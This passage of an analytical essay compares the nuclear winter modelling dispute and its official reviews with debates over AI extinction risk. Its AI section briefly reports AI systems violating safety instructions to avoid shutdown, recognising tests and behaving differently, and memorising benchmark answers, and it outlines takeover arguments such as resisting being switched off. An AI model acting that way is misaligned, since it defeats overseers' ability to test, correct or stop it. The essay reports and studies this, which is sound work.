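Ross accepts that criticism from the laboratories can be valid, and much of it is. The university studies assumed a very large amount of fuel, a high yield of soot and a mass fire after every explosion, which the National Academies consider unlikely. Los Alamos was right that somebody needed to calculate the fire instead of assuming its result. But it was wrong to draw a confident conclusion about South Asian cities from a simulation of an American suburb burning in dry air.

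University scientists have policy commitments too. In *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (August 2026), Robock, Xia and Mian urged Congress to make the Pentagon model all the effects of nuclear weapons and use the findings in its planning. They also presented the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons as a way to act on disarmament. They wrote that the question was "no longer whether nuclear war could produce severe environmental effects" but how to model them better, yet on the same pages they marked the behaviour of fires in bombed cities as a key unknown. The two statements are compatible only because of the word "could", and a reader might easily miss that the unknown leaves open whether a small war would have a severe effect at all.

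The article also lists Livermore's 2020 study among those whose results were similar to Robock's for comparable amounts of smoke. That is fair for the dense-city case, but in discussing those results Robock and his co-authors do not mention that Livermore found almost no effect from suburban fires, a finding that supports Los Alamos's position. Ross does not mention the Livermore study.

A group's interests probably affect its results most where data are missing. Given 5 Tg of soot at the same height, the Los Alamos climate model behaved much like university models, so working for a weapons laboratory made little visible difference there. The large differences come from choices about fuel, humidity and the length of the fire, and there are no measurements from a burning modern city to settle them. Los Alamos chose values that kept the smoke low, apart from its very high soot yield, while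 Toon's group chose values that produced a lot of soot. Either set of choices could reflect the group's interests or just the data and models it had available.

A shared test would help tell these explanations apart. Robock and colleagues have called for joint studies that include the weapons laboratories, and Ross thinks the laboratories should want them too. Each side could use its own model to simulate a fire lasting many hours in the same surveyed district of an Indian or Pakistani city, with agreed weather for several seasons. If the results still split according to the modelers' employers, Ross's argument would be much stronger.

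## Official reviews by the US National Academies and the United Nations

The National Academies had already proposed shared tests of this kind in their June 2025 report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. Six months earlier, the United Nations had voted to set up its own scientific panel, due to report in 2027. Congress and the UN General Assembly were now asking, on different terms, for help from atmospheric scientists, who had entered the debate about nuclear war uninvited in 1983.

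### What Congress asked for

Congress ordered the Academies' independent study in the defence act for fiscal 2021. The study was to review the environmental, social and economic effects of nuclear war in the weeks to decades afterwards, for wars ranging from small regional exchanges to large ones between major powers. The task excluded radioactive fallout.

The National Academies committee worked in two phases. It first used classified information to evaluate computer models of "source terms", the particles that the explosions and fires would send into the air. It then reviewed open research on every step from the explosions to the effects on food and trade. Outsiders cannot fully check the classified work, which dealt with the most contested point between Los Alamos and the university groups, but the public report discusses fires and smoke at length.

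Leaving out fallout may not change the estimated death toll of a large war much. In the abstract of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Brian Toon of TTAPS estimates that explosions in populated areas could kill ten times as many people as fallout, and that climate change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many as the explosions. But an attack on missile silos would involve many explosions at ground level and might burn few cities. For people downwind, fallout could be a greater danger than smoke.

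### Four wars and no forecast

The committee described four scenarios for future studies. They are an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, a smaller strategic exchange of 400, a war between regional powers using 150, and a single explosion. All four take place in the Northern Hemisphere, and the committee treated every time of year as equally likely. Like the Academies' 1975 and 1985 studies, it assumed that countries would use about half of their weapons and keep the rest to deter others.

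The university groups' 150 Tg case assumes 4,400 warheads, more than twice as many as in the committee's largest war, all aimed at urban targets. The committee wanted a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. It also objected that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads. That objection is reasonable for some work from the 1980s, but not for the research since 2007, which began with a scenario of a hundred small bombs.

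The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how any of the four wars it considered would affect the climate. The report does not establish whether 2,000 warheads would cause a nuclear winter or whether 150 would cause a famine. The committee judged that gaps in data and understanding prevented anyone from precisely predicting the outcome of a particular war.

The National Academies committee found the climate models relatively robust. It had greater doubts about the fires and their emissions, and about how ecosystems and societies would respond. Nobody knows well how collapsed buildings burn, how much smoke rain would remove, or whether firefighters could limit the fires when their own equipment and water supply might be damaged. The effects on people would depend on decisions about trade, money and food. The committee called it a paradox that governments most need knowledge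 about the parts of the problem that are most uncertain.

These findings support the university scientists on the climate models and Los Alamos on the doubts about the soot. The committee did not rank its many recommendations by importance, so an agency with a limited budget will find it harder to decide where to start.

### How shared tests would separate the uncertainties

The committee's main proposal was a series of model intercomparison projects, in which several groups run their own models with identical inputs and compare the results. Because the inputs are the same, any differences in the results must come from the models. Climate scientists adopted this method after early global climate models gave substantially different results.

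For nuclear war, the committee wanted to link such comparisons in a chain. Military experts would supply the war scenarios, fire specialists would work out what burns and how high the smoke rises, and climate, crop and economic modellers would follow. Each stage would pass on low, high and intermediate estimates, and every model at the next stage would use the same set.

This would help in studying the hundred-bomb war between India and Pakistan, for example. If the fire models disagreed about as much as the published studies do, with some estimating that 0.2 Tg of soot would reach the stratosphere and others 5 Tg, every climate model would simulate both amounts. At 5 Tg, existing climate models already give similar peak cooling, about 1.25 to 1.6 °C. If new ones did too, the remaining disagreement about the climate after this war would come almost entirely from the fire models. Crop modellers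 could study the effects of a 1.25 °C cooling before the amount of soot was settled.

Even after separating the uncertainties, a government that wants to know what a real war would do has to combine those from every stage, and the committee warned that they accumulate. Models can also agree because they contain the same error. Most plume simulations, for example, leave out the removal of smoke by rain, and comparing them with one another would not reveal how much this omission matters. The committee therefore also asked for experiments and for new measurements of what urban and suburban fires emit.

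### Criticism from two directions

The committee presented its report in a webinar with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the presenters urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". Committee members also said that only the larger wars were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, and that whether smaller wars did so would depend on the circumstances.

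That statement is stronger than the report can support, since the committee had not connected its scenarios to outcomes. It may still be right. More fires generally mean more smoke, and the laboratories' simulations showed how much depends on the weather and on what burns. But "less attention to extreme cases" is questionable advice for a study of catastrophe. The committee acknowledged that the number of explosions could be considerably higher than in its scenarios, and planning only for the likely war would leave out the one that could do the most harm.

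In the abstract for his lecture of 13 October 2026, Toon complained that "no federal agency has developed a research program", almost sixteen months after the Academies' report had recommended that several agencies pay for one. He gave examples of data that could reduce the uncertainties. Satellites now measure the types and volumes of buildings around the world, which would improve estimates of fuel, and aircraft have collected new data on wildfire smoke. He called measurements of smoke from burning buildings "non-existent", which is too strong. The Academies had compiled some, though these are a weak basis for estimating the smoke from a whole city.

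Toon added that agencies had avoided such a programme for 40 years. They funded individual studies in that time, but no lasting, coordinated effort to measure what the models now assume. Toon and his colleagues would be natural candidates for the funding, but the committee, which included a scientist from Livermore, had also found the research effort insufficient.

If Congress pays for a programme, its organisation could cause new disputes. The Academies recommended that the weapons agency convene the experts who write the war scenarios and coordinate the mapping of fuel in cities. Those two inputs largely determine estimates of how much smoke a war would produce. University scientists who already distrust the laboratories' choices would probably want to see both before accepting results based on them.

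### The vote at the United Nations

In December 2023, scientists advising the members of the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons recommended that a UN panel conduct a new study of the effects of nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand proposed the panel to the General Assembly, whose disarmament committee approved it by 144 votes to 3 on 1 November 2024. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, China voted in favour, and the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained, as the disarmament campaigners at Reaching Critical Will recorded in *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024).

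The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. The nuclear-armed states voted as they had in committee, except the United States, which the Assembly's record lists as not voting.

Britain argued that the study was unnecessary. Its ambassador, Riley, said in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear* that governments had "long been aware of the facts" and had acknowledged them in the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. This is true of blast, burns and radiation, but not of smoke, which nobody had quantified in 1968 and which the Academies still found highly uncertain in 2025.

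Laura Grego, a scientist at an American advocacy group, told the press that there was "no good rationale" for refusing an independent study, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024). Reaching Critical Will went further and claimed that the opposing states knew how destructive their weapons were and wanted to hide it from the public. The votes do not show that, because a government might accept the science and still expect opponents of its nuclear policy to use the study. Sweden, Finland and Denmark abstained. According to the organisers' report, Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), participants heard that Nordic governments reportedly feared such initiatives could be used to challenge NATO's reliance on deterrence.

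The fear had some basis. Reaching Critical Will called the study "a useful tool" for building support for abolishing nuclear weapons, and predicted before the panel existed that its findings would expose deterrence as a dangerous gamble. The resolution's preamble also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the most effective guarantee against nuclear war. The panel's instructions are more neutral. In the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), member states told the panel to work free from political influence and to identify where scientists agree and where they need more research.

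### The panel and its work

The panel has a broader task than the Academies' committee. It must examine the physical effects of nuclear war, explicitly including radiation, and the consequences for society, and it may commission new studies and models. Its members are unpaid and serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The UN supports their work partly through voluntary contributions, including money from Ireland and New Zealand, so the panel may not be able to afford much new modelling.

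Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the panel's 21 members in July 2025 from government nominations and a public call. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists specialists in fields including radiation, atmospheric chemistry, the oceans, public health, animal nutrition and supply chains. One member, Georgiy Stenchikov, modelled nuclear winter in Moscow in 1983 and with Robock in 2007. Another is Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, whom Ross had criticised for asking scientists to be "even handed". Zhao Wuwen comes from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

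At their first meeting, in September 2025, the members chose the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto as chair and Andrew Haines, a public health researcher in London, as vice-chair. They formed three working groups, on the physical effects of the explosions, including fire and climate; the direct harm to people, farming and ecosystems; and the economic and political consequences. Cetto (2025), in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, told member states that the groups would meet every two or three weeks.

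On 30 April 2026 the panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners at UN headquarters. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes requests at the meeting for more openness and for affected communities to be heard. The UN's disarmament office scheduled further sessions in Geneva for 14 and 18 September. Outside experts have also written for the panel. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an invited research overview that drew on the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, later appeared in a newsletter.

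Some people connected with the panel have described its conclusions in advance. Masao Tomonaga, a panel member who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and became a doctor there, told reporters at the first meeting that the panel hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". The Japan Times also quoted him as saying that a world without nuclear weapons was impossible unless countries abandoned deterrence. His experience is relevant to the panel's work on medical effects, but even the 150 Tg famine study does not predict human extinction. In *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), said the panel did not aim to be alarmist. But she also wanted it to help explain why nobody could win a nuclear war, which treats that conclusion as already known.

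At a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons on 3 December 2026, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) welcomed the panel. It also welcomed a separate decision by health ministers to have the World Health Organization update its assessment of nuclear war for the first time in more than thirty years. IPPNW told delegates that a war with a fraction of today's weapons would cause a nuclear winter and leave billions of people facing famine, but gave no range or probability (IPPNW 2026). In the famine study, 47 Tg of soot does leave billions without food, but Robock's group had considered the cooling from even 50 Tg too mild to call a nuclear winter.

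### From climate to supply chains

Much of the newest work for policymakers is about how the damage would spread through trade, energy and finance. The Stockholm workshop of June 2026 brought together scientists, lawyers and officials under Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with arms control. One speaker pointed out that ports now free of ice might freeze after a nuclear war, so a country would need more icebreakers to keep importing food. Medicines and vaccines depend on equally long supply chains. Pugwash published papers from the workshop in November in *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

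Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York, made a related case in October in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*. He wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Ritchie argued that modern systems for food, water, power and money are built for efficiency and have little slack, so even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far from the explosions. He wanted governments to make these systems more resilient as well as to prevent nuclear war.

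Unlike the case for nuclear winter, this argument does not depend on how high the soot rises. A few bombs on major ports could interrupt trade even if rain removed all the smoke. But the argument is no less uncertain, because it depends on how societies would respond, which the Academies found among the hardest things to predict. Nobody knows, for example, whether governments would stop exporting food, as the famine study assumed.

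### Who chose the scientists and the question

The two reviews are likely to carry weight with different audiences. Congress set the question for the Academies' study, the Academies chose the committee, and the weapons agency helped present the result, so officials in Washington would find it difficult to dismiss the study as the work of campaigners. Governments elsewhere have less reason to defer to it, particularly on fallout, which it did not cover.

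States without nuclear weapons supplied most of the votes for the UN panel, and the Secretary-General chose its members. This gives a voice to countries that might starve because of a war between other states. However, only one of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the panel, and none of its members was appointed from an institution in Russia, India or Pakistan. The absence of Indian and Pakistani institutions also matters for the science, because a good estimate of smoke from a South Asian war requires surveys of cities in both countries.

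The choice of disciplines may prove a more serious weakness. Nobody on the UN's list of members holds a post in fire research, although the Los Alamos and university groups disagree most about fire. The panel can consult fire specialists and commission work from them. If it does not, it will have to choose among existing smoke estimates without a specialist in how cities burn. The Academies' committee gave fire a chapter and named fire scientists among the communities that should carry out the new research, but it could not fund it.

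## What the case shows about outside disciplines and AI risk

Several writers have used nuclear winter to think about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In February 2024 the security scholars Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected to the comparison in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argued that it repeated the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War. In their view AI was more like a nuclear winter, whose effects would spread through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. They already saw such disruption in disinformation, political polarisation and synthetic media.

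The analogy fits the newer research on famine and supply chains, in which much of the harm depends on how farmers, traders and governments respond. It fits the 1980s debate less well, because Sagan's threshold made his argument nearly all-or-nothing too. The 2023 statement compared AI with nuclear war only as a priority and did not say that an AI catastrophe would be sudden.

Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, suggest that scientists' concern about human survival may have influenced global policy most directly in the case of nuclear winter. They credit Sagan and his colleagues with stirring opposition to missile defence, inspiring the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985 and helping to keep arms talks going. One lesson they draw is that scientists should make such findings public and argue for them, even when that is controversial. They interpret the history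 more confidently than Scouras and colleagues do. Beard and Bronson are more cautious about how scientists should speak, acknowledging that the public's demand for exact answers has encouraged some to make claims that later events did not bear out.

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worried more about the harm advocacy could do. In a 2021 podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, he said that Sagan's antiwar activism gave people, particularly in the military, a reason to suspect bias in the many choices that go into a model. He had therefore supported paying for more research, and he especially valued critical work that would show if the theory was wrong. Seitz's essay shows that this suspicion existed, but nobody has measured how many officials Sagan's activism put off.

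Shulman also made a simpler argument about the stakes than Sagan's appeal to 500 trillion future people. American agencies spend up to $4 million to save one life. At that rate, the lives of all Americans are worth about $1.3 quadrillion, and lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $1.3 billion to the United States, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. Anyone proposing a particular measure would still have to show that it lowers the chance by that much.

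### Outside accounts of AI risk and how the field received them

The best-known outside account of AI risk came from philosophy. In 2002 Nick Bostrom wrote that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligent machine goals that "lead it to annihilate humankind". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the two theses on which such arguments often depend. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very intelligent one need not have humane goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. In Bostrom's example, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might switch it off and because it can use the material in their bodies.

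The argument had some precedent in computing. Alan Turing warned in 1950 that machines might take control, and the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and Irving Good raised similar fears in the 1960s. Even so, AI researchers gave the philosophers a poor reception, according to Krueger, an AI researcher himself. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 magazine comment, he recalled that researchers had been too quick to dismiss outsiders as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. He thought the reasons were mainly historical. After several waves of hype came to nothing, most of the field had stopped asking what would happen if it succeeded and worked on narrower tasks such as driving. This is one researcher's recollection, and he wanted his colleagues to take the danger seriously, but he had spent ten years among them.

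By 2023 leading AI scientists had taken up the warning and others openly rejected it. That summer an editorial in *Nature*, the journal whose editor had doubted nuclear winter in 1984, described talk of an AI doomsday as "fearmongering" that distracted from present harms. It also suggested that such talk helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The philosopher Huw Price replied that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) uses commercial aviation to set a very crude upper limit on the probability that can be ignored. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the chance of an accident is roughly one in 10 million per flight.

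Price's example of unheeded expert warnings was the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets' seals warned that the seals might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them and the shuttle exploded. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of such a failure, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. Price acknowledged that the engineers' expertise was much clearer in that case, because they had designed the part they were worried about.

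His rule is a good reason to investigate a danger but is less useful for deciding how to respond to it. Sagan's comparison to Russian roulette had the same problem. Nobody could show that a new technology has less than a one in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, so the rule would count against almost anything that someone could plausibly connect with extinction.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted to change what counts as an existential risk from AI. She argued that most writers imagine a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very powerful system suddenly destroys or permanently cripples humanity. Her alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, is that smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs build up and interact, weakening institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

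If this is right, the everyday social harms of AI are part of the same problem as extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had treated them as separate in a 2023 interview. He said his concerns "are different" from Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI ethics, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Gebru is also a computer scientist, so this is a dispute within the field too.

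Kasirzadeh's hypothesis shares a weakness with Sagan's threshold. It predicts collapse once the harms pass a critical level, but she leaves others to find that level. Until somebody does, any amount of damage short of collapse is compatible with the hypothesis. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a later paper she co-wrote on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. The panel also describes a gradual erosion of the "shared reality" that public trust depends on. The citation shows that official assessors read work from outside computer science, but neither it nor the panel's description endorses her hypothesis.

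### Where the two cases differ

| | Nuclear winter | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Mainly atmospheric and planetary scientists | Philosophers and other outsiders, and many leading AI researchers |
| What could test the claim | Climate models, wildfires and small experimental fires | Experiments on the systems themselves |
| Who controls the evidence | Governments hold the war plans and weapons data; universities can run climate models | Mostly the companies that build the systems |
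| Who pays for research | Mostly governments in the 1980s, later also foundations | Industry, to a large extent |
| How the warning reached the public | A magazine article and a conference, 54 days before the paper | Open letters, interviews and posts by researchers |

The largest difference is who gives the warnings. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped create modern AI, and Paul Christiano, who has also warned of an AI takeover, helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback. In September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. In this respect they are less like TTAPS than like the Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago whom Beard and Bronson describe. In June 1945 those scientists helped produce the Franck report, which foresaw a nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. Although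 they understood the bomb, their advice failed, and the United States bombed Hiroshima two months later.

Working in the field gives a scientist standing to warn about AI risk, but it does not supply the missing evidence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put it at 10 to 25 percent and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton's figure is 10 to 20 percent, but he said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

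The smoke estimates of 1983 were also very uncertain, but critics could dispute each number used to calculate them, as Small did for wildfires. The probabilities that Axios collected are not broken down into their assumptions, so a critic cannot tell which assumption makes Yampolskiy's figure so much higher than Amodei's.

AI researchers can experiment on the thing they worry about, which gives them an advantage over people who study nuclear war. In laboratory tests, some AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Like the smoke from the Canadian and Australian wildfires, these results show that part of the feared process can happen, but not how a much more capable system would behave outside the laboratory. As Krueger points out, no safe experiment can settle whether such a system would kill everyone.

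The United Nations panel warns that AI models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Atmospheric scientists do not have this problem, because smoke rises in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Some AI models have also memorised the answers to published tests, and many tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

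AI also changes much faster than the weapons and physics at issue in the nuclear winter dispute. When Robock's group returned to the subject in 2007, the arsenals had shrunk, but soot still absorbed sunlight as it had in 1983. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become about three to eight times longer between annual assessments.

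Governments kept some of their research on nuclear war secret, but nobody knew how much smoke a burning modern city would produce, because nobody had measured it. With AI, much of the evidence exists, but the developers hold it. The panel reports that companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, that they largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It says that without independent testing of the kind required for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

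Outside researchers can download and examine AI models whose developers release the weights, the numbers set during training. To look inside closed models, they need the company's permission. Like AI companies, the weapons laboratories were judging a danger they had helped to create, but they belonged to a government, and Congress could order a study. Legislators can also impose duties on companies, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

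Motives are even harder to read in the AI debate than they were in the nuclear dispute. Officials who relied on nuclear weapons had an obvious reason to play nuclear winter down. An AI company might exaggerate a danger to make its product look powerful, as *Nature* suggested, or play the danger down because investors want the company to build quickly, a pressure Axios describes. Since a company's interests could explain either a warning or a reassurance, knowing who employs a speaker does little to show who is right.

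Publicity about extinction from AI may also have less effect than the example of 1983 suggests. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. The paper argues that the film *The Day After* moved audiences because millions of people then alive remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. It claims too confidently that the film changed opinion and policy, given that the surveys Powell examined show no large new rise in fear. The test also took place before the warnings from Anthropic's staff, which drew attention to extinction again.

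### Publishing first, and separating findings from remedies

One case cannot prove a rule about how outsiders should behave. We cannot know what would have happened in 1983 if Sagan had waited for *Science* to print the paper. Nuclear winter is also an unusual case, remembered because the quarrel was so public. Outside warnings that specialists quietly accepted, or that came to nothing, leave less of a record. Even how to judge this warning is unclear, since scientists still disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The case can still show the drawbacks of advice that sounds obviously right, though it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

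Publishing before campaigning would have answered Maddox's complaint and delayed the campaign by 54 days. It would not have prevented the argument over the 100-megaton war, because the high smoke estimate was also in the published paper. It could not easily have helped with Kuwait either, because the wells were already burning when Sagan gave his forecast. Publication alone may also attract little notice, as the public learned of nuclear winter from *Parade* and not from Crutzen and Birks's earlier paper.

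The United Nations panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments need evidence to act but it may arrive too late. A rule against announcing results before peer review is complete would make this worse, because companies do not wait for peer review before releasing new systems. A narrower rule would avoid this problem by requiring anyone who announces a result to release the full calculation on the same day. TTAPS could have done so in October 1983. The 2023 statement on extinction would fail this rule because its signatories had no calculation to release, and a warning based on a company's unpublished tests would fail because nobody outside the company could check it.

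Separating findings from policy recommendations has a better, though mixed, record. Sagan's call for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals made it easier for Perle to dismiss his testimony as politics. The National Research Council's panel limited itself to atmospheric effects, and both Sagan and Weinberger could cite its report. This protected the panel's standing but did not settle what policy to adopt. Separation can also leave out what decision-makers most need to know, as when Weinberger's report omitted the effects on food supplies.

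The UN's AI panel has a mandate to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. At the launch of its report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel itself strayed from that mandate when it called a platform based at the United Nations "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The suggestion may be sensible, but it came from a UN body and would give the UN a larger role.

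Some campaigners instead propose to campaign on issues other than their main concern. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health to build public demand for measures against AI risks in general, because talk of extinction does not mobilise people. These harms matter in their own right. But Sagan was open about his real reason, and if campaigners who mainly fear extinction are not, opponents can fairly say that their stated reason is not the true one.

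### The UN panel and the developers

Joint assessment is the hardest of the proposed remedies to arrange. Perle refused to join one with Soviet scientists, and university scientists are still asking for one with the weapons laboratories. The UN's AI panel tests how far such cooperation can go when private companies hold the evidence.

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' account of the session. China and Russia voted in favour. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported. American opposition matters because the US government is best placed to make developers cooperate. American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models released in 2025, and the United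 States holds about three quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, treats this as a threat to the panel's independence. These members might also bring practical knowledge, as Lundquist of Livermore could for the National Academies. But they serve as individuals, and their membership does not give the panel access to their employers' files. The panel's task is to assess existing research, so it still depends heavily on what the companies decide to publish.

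Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel warns that developers test their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. They wanted the panel to explain how it corrects for this. They also objected that it had published no declarations of members' interests. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. They stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so they were not hostile to the idea of a panel.

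The critics' charge that the panel smoothed over disagreement is only partly fair. The panel reports conflicting studies. For instance, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. But the panel says little about where its own members disagree, noting only that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell whether it emphasizes catastrophic risk because of the weight of the evidence or, as the critics suspect, because of the interests of some prominent members. Bengio is one of the panel's two chairs. The TTAPS authors on the 1985 panel were in a similar position, though that panel's chairman came from another field.

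The AI panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report about three months later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years over each cycle, and governments approve its summaries. A cycle that long would be useless for AI, but it allows for extensive review. The AI panel had to begin work without settled rules of procedure. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so it cannot examine whether AI might make a nuclear war more likely.

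The shared tests that the National Academies proposed for nuclear winter suggest what a fuller joint assessment of AI would require. A developer and an independent laboratory could run the same agreed tests on the same system and publish both sets of results. The laboratory would also need access to the system's internal workings, to look for signs that the model had recognised the test. Companies could arrange such tests now, whereas researchers cannot burn a city to compare fire models. The UN panel's first full report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report will have to rely on developers' own figures wherever they have refused independent laboratories access to their systems' internal workings.
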